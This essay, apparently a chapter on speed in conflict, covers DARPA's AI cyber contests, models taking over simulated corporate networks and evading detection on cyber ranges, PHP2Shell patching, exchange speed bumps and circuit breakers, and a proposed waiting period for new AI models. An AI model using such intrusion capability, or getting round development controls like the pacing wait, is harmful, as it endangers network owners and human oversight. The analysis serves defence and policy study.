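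The contest also penalized break-ins lightly. *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities* (2019) uses it to warn that reducing security to one number can reward bad security. A machine that suffered a break-in lost 100 points a round and could recover fully. A hospital that loses its patients' records cannot get them back by patching later, so it should not leave a serious flaw open because an attack is only 24% likely.

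### The AI Cyber Challenge and the 2026 ranges

DARPA used real software in its next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and relied heavily on language models. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analyse the final, in which seven systems worked without human help for about 143 hours. The systems examined 53 projects based on open-source programs, the largest with 4.9 million lines of code. Each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, taking 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

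The systems did not attack one another this time. A patch was worth up to six points, and a proof that a flaw existed was worth up to two. Both lost value over time, falling to half by the deadline, so speed could at most double the value of a patch. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's paper, gives the deadline as six or twelve hours.

Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the differences in score to whether the systems kept running. Team Atlanta won with 392.8 points, nearly 80% more than Trail of Bits in second place. Two strong competitors fell behind, probably because one project needed about a terabyte of disk space. Another system ran out of memory after submitting more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw. Fewer than a third of Theori's patches were correct, and without the resulting penalties for inaccuracy it would have finished second instead of third.

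Systems also still had to wait for a program to rebuild before they could test a patch. Rebuilding took between 16 seconds and more than eight minutes. For a system that thinks 1,000 times faster than a human, eight minutes is more than five days of subjective time.

Models can now carry out multi-step attacks as well as find flaws in a single program. Researchers test them on simulated networks called cyber ranges, where an intruder has to get from one computer to another. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, built a range that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network. Earlier in 2026, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the attack in three of ten attempts, and a newer version succeeded in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

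In December, the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported results from its hardest range. Both OpenAI models took over the simulated company's network in every completed run, without human help. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded on this range. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The network was hardened and had no planted way in, so the models had to do original security research. But the conditions helped them, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, a setup error gave them extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network.

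The test had no defender, so it cannot show whether a fast intruder would outpace one. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation by Irregular, suggests what difference a defender might make. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 100% of Irregular's individual tests of finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In tests of evading detection, it succeeded in 52%, against 51% for the older model, and it did not successfully attack a fully hardened target. An alert defender may therefore still catch an intruder that is very good at getting in, provided a person or program responds before the intruder has finished.

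An intruder who controls a military headquarters' network could not only act faster than the staff but also slow the staff's OODA loop by delaying or falsifying messages. Boyd recommended slowing an opponent's loop, and this method would work even if the intruder had spent months getting in.

### Days to attack and weeks to patch

Attackers often act faster than organisations can patch. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known attack on the flaw fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023. CrowdStrike, another security company, found that criminals in 2024 took an average of 48 minutes to move from the first computer they entered to a second. The fastest took 51 seconds.

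Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet. They fully fixed only about 54% of these flaws during the year. The three companies studied different flaws and victims, so their figures are only roughly comparable, but those differences can't explain a gap between minutes and weeks. All the figures predate the models of 2026.

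Little of the 32 days is likely to be spent thinking. Someone has to find out which computers run the affected software, check that the fix does not break anything and agree on a time to restart the machines. If an AI writes a patch in 45 minutes instead of two days, a customer who takes a month to install it is still exposed for most of that month.

### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. In October 2026, its developers had to fix two critical flaws that let attackers run code on a server without logging in. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. The episode became known as PHP2Shell, and *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) describes the mass patching that followed worldwide.

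- On 17 October, four days before a fix was available, Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit the flaws, according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026).
- One day before the planned announcement, details of the flaws leaked, as Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*, reported.
- On 21 October, PHP released emergency fixes for four versions of the language. Website operators spent the day working out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to tell whether it had worked.
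- During the emergency, the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's later account.
- Soon after the release, attempts to use the flaws became widespread. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, adds that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.
- By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation.

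AI shortened the search for the flaws, but people caused most of the later delays. Someone apparently knew about the flaws before the leak, and a faster patch could not have helped an operator who did not know whether a server ran PHP. Limiting access was quicker than patching because a site could do it before a fix was released.

The expected wave of break-ins had not appeared after five days. Rapid patching may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to exploit on ordinary servers than on decoys. Some victims may also not have noticed yet, since intruders who want to keep their access have good reason to avoid detection.

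Constantin (2026) reports in *PHP flags a third PHP2Shell flaw and skips the emergency fix* that PHP's developers disclosed a third flaw, exploitable only with a very unlikely combination of settings, and left its fix for a routine release instead of an emergency one. Their choice was similar to the one the machines had to make in Las Vegas. An emergency update means work and possibly downtime for millions of sites, so it makes sense only when an attack is likely enough.

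A month later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Some attackers had combined automated tools with cheap open models, and others had bought access to better models from illicit resellers. According to CyberScoop, the centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not novel, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all those it had seen. This suggests that the main effect so far has been that attackers exploit long-standing security failings sooner and more often. However, the centre was describing only the attacks it knew about, and the most capable intruders are the least likely to be detected.

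### Whether speed favours attack or defence

DARPA hoped that machine speed would help defenders. Its programme overview, *Cyber Grand Challenge*, suggests that such machines might someday overturn a status quo dominated by attackers. Software makers have one large advantage because they can search their own code before anyone else sees it. If they find and fix a flaw before release, no customer has to patch it, and the attacker's speed doesn't matter.

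Attackers have the advantage once the software is in use. They need only one flaw, they do not have to keep anything running, and they usually lose little when an attempt fails. In the 2016 contest, too, a failed attack carried no penalty, while every patch took the service offline for a round. Attackers can also compare a patched version with the old one to learn where to look for the flaw.

Suppose defenders fix half of the remaining vulnerable servers in each patching period, and attackers need some time after the fix is released to work out an attack. The table shows how the share of servers still exposed when the attacks begin depends on both sides' speeds.

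| Patching period | Attacks begin after 5 days | Attacks begin after 1 hour |
|---|---|---|
| 32 days | 90% | 99.9% |
| 1 day | 3% | 97% |

Attackers gain little from greater speed when defenders are slow, because nearly all the servers are exposed anyway. Once defenders patch within about a day, the attackers' speed almost entirely determines how many servers are exposed. Faster patching alone then achieves little unless it takes only minutes, which few organisations could manage just by having their staff work faster.

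AI probably now favours attackers against old software that many separate owners have to update, such as PHP. It is more likely to favour defenders where one company writes the software, checks it with the same models and can update every copy itself. The balance could shift as people use AI to remove long-standing flaws from widely used programs, although they are also using it to write new code, with new flaws, faster than before.

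## Speed bumps, circuit breakers and tripwires

A defender who cannot respond faster may still be able to make the attacker wait. Stock exchanges have tried this for years and provide most of the evidence on how well it works.

### What a delay does to a speed advantage

Call the slow side's cycle time S and the fast side's F, so that the fast side completes S/F cycles for each of its opponent's. If a rule makes both sides wait an extra time w in every cycle, that ratio falls to

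(S + w)/(F + w)

Suppose the slow side needs one second per cycle and the fast side one millisecond.

| Wait added to each cycle | Slow side's cycles per hour | Fast side's cycles per hour | Ratio | Fast side's lead in one round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,600 | 3,600,000 | 1,000 | 999 milliseconds |
| 0.1 seconds | 3,273 | 35,644 | 10.9 | 999 milliseconds |
| 1 second | 1,800 | 3,596 | 2.0 | 999 milliseconds |
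| 10 seconds | 327 | 360 | 1.1 | 999 milliseconds |

If both sides must add a wait as long as the slow side's own decision cycle, the slow side's total time is less than twice its opponent's, however fast the opponent is. For a headquarters with a twelve-hour cycle, that wait is twelve hours.

An equal delay helps the slower side in a contest of many rounds but not in a race to be first, because the faster side's lead in a single round stays the same. If the town made both café owners wait a month between price changes, the owner with the chalkboard could change her prices only slightly more often than her rival. But if a nearby office gave its catering contract to the first café to send a quote, delaying both quotes by a month would still leave her first.

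A rule can change who wins a race only if it delays one side more than the other. If attacks have to wait and defensive moves do not, the defender acts first whenever the delay is longer than S − F, here 999 milliseconds. More speed then barely helps the attacker, because even thinking infinitely fast would save only one more millisecond.

A rule can also collect everything that arrives during an interval and treat it as simultaneous. Speed then matters only when news comes so late in the interval that the fast side can respond before it ends but the slow side can't. With intervals of length B, the chance of that is (S − F)/B, or about 10% for ten-second intervals.

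Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed that exchanges trade this way, in frequent batch auctions. All trades in a batch happen at one price. If ten firms want the same outdated offer, they have to outbid one another, so most of the gain goes to the seller instead of the firm with the fastest connection. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) cites a laboratory study by Aldrich and López Vargas in which batch auctions improved liquidity, the ease of trading without moving the price. But exchanges would have to rebuild their trading systems to switch to batches, and most exchanges that wanted to slow traders down chose simpler delays. Taiwan's stock exchange gave up batches for continuous trading in March 2020.

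### Speed bumps on exchanges

IEX, an American exchange, sends every incoming message through a 38-mile coil of cable, which delays it by 350 microseconds. *Order protection through delayed messaging* (Aldrich and Friedman, 2017) points out that the coil alone protects nobody, because messages leave it in the order they entered. IEX protects pegged orders, whose prices follow the best prices across all American exchanges, by exempting their price updates from the delay. When the best prices change, IEX updates the pegged orders at once, while a fast trader's attempt to trade at the old price is still in the cable. The delay can be very short because it only has to exceed the fast trader's lead, which was usually far less than 350 microseconds in the London races.

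A study by Hu found that spreads narrowed by about 3% after regulators approved IEX as a full exchange. Investors who use pegged orders for protection have a disadvantage, because visible orders at the same price go ahead of theirs. *Are Speed Bumps Beneficial?* (Aramian and Comerton-Forde, 2023) puts IEX's market share at only 2.1%, which makes it hard to predict what would happen if every exchange copied it.

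#### TSX Alpha and the cost to other exchanges

TSX Alpha, a Canadian exchange, introduced a random delay of one to three milliseconds in September 2015. Market makers could post and cancel offers without the delay if they paid a higher fee and offered a minimum number of shares. Large investors usually split an order among several exchanges and send all the pieces at once. The fastest market makers on Alpha could now see the first pieces trade elsewhere and withdraw their own offers before the piece sent to Alpha got through the delay.

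*The Value of a Millisecond* (Chen, Foley and colleagues, 2017) found that about two-thirds of the shares on offer at Alpha disappeared in this way once buying or selling began on any exchange, up from 15% before the change. Market makers' losses to better-informed traders fell by 0.6 cents a share on Alpha and rose by 0.3 cents elsewhere. Across the whole Canadian market, spreads widened by about 0.2 cents.

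A later study by Anderson and colleagues, reviewed by Aramian and Comerton-Forde, found a neutral or slightly positive effect on the market as a whole. The dispute is hard to settle because Alpha changed its fees on the same day it introduced the delay. To account for this, Chen and colleagues compared Alpha with CX2, an exchange with the same kind of fees but no delay. Fast market makers earned more on Alpha than on CX2, and slower ones earned less. We can therefore be more confident that the delay helped the fastest firms at other market makers' expense than we can be about its effect on the whole market.

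#### Eurex and the spending on speed

In June 2019, Eurex began delaying some orders for French and German share options. The delay applies only to aggressive orders, which trade against an existing offer, and gives market makers up to three milliseconds to withdraw outdated offers. *Securing Passive Liquidity* (Le Moign, 2024) examined French options that trade on both Eurex and its rival Euronext. Spreads fell by 8.5% on Eurex and by 7.2% on Euronext, which had no delay, and traders offered more contracts on both.

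These results are encouraging, but the delay probably does not explain all of them. The delay also applied to options that trade only on Eurex, and for those Le Moign found fewer high-frequency traders but no other effect, so competition between the two exchanges may explain some of the results. Eurex was satisfied enough to extend the delay to all its share and index options by February 2022.

Even a delay that applies to some orders and not others does little to stop firms from spending money on speed. In *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?*, Khapko and Zoican had 56 students in Toronto race for outdated offers posted by a computer. Before each race, the students could spend an allowance on getting their orders in sooner. They spent 75% of it when there was no delay, and about as much when everyone had to wait. Delaying the students but not the computer's cancellations cut their spending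 by 20%. The students still had to beat one another, and the delay didn't change that.

In 2016 Aquis, a European exchange, went further and barred firms that trade with their own money from accepting other people's offers, which amounts to an infinite delay. Spreads on Aquis fell by 11%, and a study by Qu found no harm to other exchanges. In the United States, spreads also narrowed when rain interrupted the microwave links between Chicago and New York and the fastest traders lost their lead.

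Few exchanges have followed these examples. Aramian and Comerton-Forde suggest that exchanges fear losing high-frequency traders, who bring in much of their revenue. Critics also question whether it is fair to delay only some orders. Baldauf and Mollner (2019), in *Asymmetric speed bumps*, reply that the rules distinguish between kinds of order, not between people. They expect competition to make market makers pass their gains on to investors. The Canadian evidence suggests that this depends on whether slower market makers can also use the exemption.

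### Halting a market

A circuit breaker halts trading only when prices move too far. American exchanges had a market-wide one during the flash crash of 2010, but prices fell slightly less than the 10% needed to trigger it. Regulators then lowered the threshold and introduced price bands for individual shares.

For most large companies, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. A share that has averaged $25 can trade between $23.75 and $26.25. If the lowest offer to sell reaches the bottom of the band, or the highest offer to buy reaches the top, traders have 15 seconds to accept or cancel it. Otherwise trading in that share stops for five minutes.

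The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 of these 15-second limit states in 2025, up 29% on the year before, and 10,763 five-minute pauses, up 22%, so about one limit state in nine led to a pause. An average trading day had about 43 pauses, mostly in smaller companies' shares. The thousand or so largest companies together had fewer than one every two days. The bands apply only during the normal trading day. In May 2026, the committee was preparing separate bands for overnight trading, which exchanges planned to start in December.

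Market-wide halts are much rarer. Trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, for another 15 if it falls 13%, and for the rest of the day if it falls 20%. The index reached the first threshold four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The table uses figures from the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges wrote with advisers from trading firms.

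| Date in 2020 | Start of halt | Largest fall that day | Fall at the close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34:13 | 8.0% | 7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 | 12.2% | 12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 | 9.8% | 5.2% |

The halt on 16 March began one second after the market opened. On all four days, every share in the index was trading again within 15 minutes after the halt ended, and prices soon became steadier. The group concluded that the halts had probably calmed the market without doing harm.

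Stopping every connected market at once was harder. The Chicago exchange CME did not receive the automatic signal, so its staff listened for the announcement on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute later. Traders exchanged about 4,400 contracts in the meantime.

Each European exchange halts trading in individual shares separately. *Market impacts of circuit breakers* (Guillaumie, Loiacono and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when only a share's main exchange halted trading. Trading nearly stopped on the other exchanges, even though they remained open, because investors waited for the main exchange to set a new price. After the halts, prices moved less, but spreads were wider.

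### The magnet effect

Some economists think the prospect of a trading halt can speed up a fall in prices, which they call the magnet effect. An investor who fears getting locked in sells while he can. His sale pushes the price closer to the threshold for a halt, which gives the next investor more reason to sell.

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model that predicts the magnet effect, in which a market close to the threshold for a trading halt becomes more likely to reach it. They tested the model on S&P 500 futures trading between 2013 and 2020. As the market approached the threshold, prices swung more widely, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. These results fit the model, but they are only moderate evidence for the effect, because markets also behave this way when traders are frightened and there is no threshold.

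In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Falling prices triggered it on two of its first four trading days, and the authorities quickly abolished it. In *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China*, Wang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and delayed the adjustment of prices to news.

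The American evidence from 2020 is mixed. Kodres, in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, thought that prices fell faster as they neared the threshold. Researchers at the WFE, the exchanges' international trade group, found that traders traded less aggressively just before the halts. The MWCB Working Group notes that the index fell 6.07% on 11 March without reaching the threshold, and that it did not reach the next threshold, 13%, after any of the four halts. Both groups represent exchanges that run such halts, but these price movements are a matter of record.

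Differences in design could explain much of the disagreement. China's second threshold was only two percentage points below the first, and reaching it closed the market for the day. The United States had a similar rule on 27 October 1997, when trading paused after a 4.5% fall, resumed, and closed early after prices fell again. Reviewers later judged both halts unnecessary and thought the nearby second threshold might have added to the selling. In March 2020, the second US threshold was six percentage points below the first and would have brought only another short pause, so investors had less reason to rush to sell.

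The benefit of the 2020 halts is also uncertain. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts made prices more volatile just after reopening but brought buyers back to the shares that had fallen furthest. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, told Vereckey in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that the market would probably have been fine without them. He would prefer a breaker that responds to signs of disorderly trading as well as to price.

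### Payment holds, guessing limits and demolished bridges

Banks can delay a suspicious payment while they check it. In February 2016, hackers who had broken into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank sent the Federal Reserve Bank of New York 35 orders to transfer almost a billion dollars in total. They sent them on a Thursday night, at the start of the weekend in Dhaka. New York blocked 30 of the orders, partly because the address of a bank branch on Jupiter Street in Manila matched a name on a sanctions list. That check stopped most of the money by luck, since its designers had meant it to catch something else. The hackers still got away with $81 million, helped by a public holiday in the Philippines the following Monday. The weekend and the holiday gave them enough time that they did not need to think faster than the bankers.

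Since October 2024, British law has let banks hold a payment for up to 72 extra hours when they have reason to suspect fraud. These holds also delay honest customers, some of whom will be trying to buy a house that day. Suppose one payment in 10,000 is fraudulent, and a bank's software flags 90% of the frauds and 1% of the honest payments. The bank will then hold about 111 honest payments for every fraud it stops.

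Limits on the number of attempts can remove the advantage of speed. A bank card typically locks after three wrong PINs. There are 10,000 four-digit PINs, so a thief who guesses at random has a 3 in 10,000 chance, however fast he guesses. But the limit works only if every guess goes through a system that counts it. A thief who steals a company's file of scrambled passwords can test billions of guesses on his own computers, where no limit applies.

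Power companies use devices that disconnect equipment automatically, because a short circuit can destroy it before a person can react. On 14 August 2003, one of these devices in Ohio disconnected a major power line that was overloaded but had no short circuit. The heavy current and low voltage had produced the same readings as a short circuit. The line's load shifted to other lines, and the devices protecting those lines disconnected them too, which spread the failure. Within about seven minutes, it had reached much of the north-eastern United States and Ontario, and about 50 million people lost power.

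Armies can use obstacles to delay an enemy more than themselves. Blowing up a bridge, for example, delays an army that has to cross it much more than one already on the far side. During the Cold War, Switzerland kept explosives built into many of its bridges and tunnels. A prepared response like this can come too early or too late. In October 1944, an Allied bomb set off the charges on a German bridge in Cologne and destroyed it months before the Allies arrived. To avoid a repeat, Hitler ordered his troops not to place charges on the Rhine bridges until the enemy was close, which left the defenders at Remagen less prepared when the Americans reached it on 7 March 1945. They had too little explosive, so the bridge stayed up when the charges went off, and the Americans crossed.

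Iran's provincial commands, which had permission to fire without asking, may have made the opposite mistake when they struck Oman.

#### Staying below the threshold and using the wait

An adversary who knows the threshold can stay below it. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000, so criminals split their deposits, and in 1986 Congress made that a crime. Depositing a million dollars in cash takes 112 visits at $9,000 each. Software could split an electronic transfer into 112 parts with almost no effort, so the defender would have to add up payments across accounts and over time. Keeping the threshold secret makes this evasion harder, but Guillaumie and colleagues note that traders may be less willing to post offers if they do not know when a halt will come or how long it will last.

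A fast adversary can also use a halt to plan. At a speedup factor of 1,000, a 15-minute halt gives it 250 hours of thought, or about six working weeks. The defender benefits only if people can use the halt to do something that the adversary cannot get round by thinking, such as cancelling an order, changing a password or telephoning a customer. The halt must therefore be long enough for them to act. Fifteen minutes may be enough for a trader, but a company that needs a month to install a security update would gain almost nothing.

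### A waiting period for new AI models

AI companies use their models to help build better ones, so each generation can speed up work on the next. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His follow-up that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would make a company wait 60 to 90 days after training a much stronger model before using it in research on the next one. He calls this wait a "control rod".

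On the simplest calculation, a 60-day wait would matter more as development got faster. It would make a 180-day generation a third longer, but if AI shortened a generation to ten days, the same wait would make it seven times as long.

The calculation assumes that work stops during the wait, but researchers would continue with the previous model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, applied the rule to a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are short because the previous model would be only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped that pacing might gain a year or two. The figures depend on an uncertain forecast, but the objection is sound. The better argument for the wait is that it gives people two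 months to test a model before it helps shape its successors.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. The mathematician Olle Häggström finds this hopelessly short in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that the company is also delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An American law would delay only companies within its reach, which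 would put American companies at a disadvantage against Chinese ones unless China accepted a similar rule.

Others object to the source of the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to the September essay, Karpf (2026) questioned whether the AI industry should regulate itself and pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. If every company had to wait equally, the leader would keep its lead. But Anthropic's 14-day rule applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar law would delay the leader most and let other companies catch up, so self-interest alone does not easily explain the proposal. In December, Terry (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's ideas had met a chilly reception outside Anthropic.

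A law would also have to define how much stronger a new model must be before the wait applies, in a way that a company couldn't evade by training a series of models, each a little better than the last. The wait would also be hard to enforce from outside, because a company can use a model internally without releasing it. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the plan's other principles, including a requirement for evaluators inside each company with access like that of employees. These evaluators could check whether researchers had started using a new model early.
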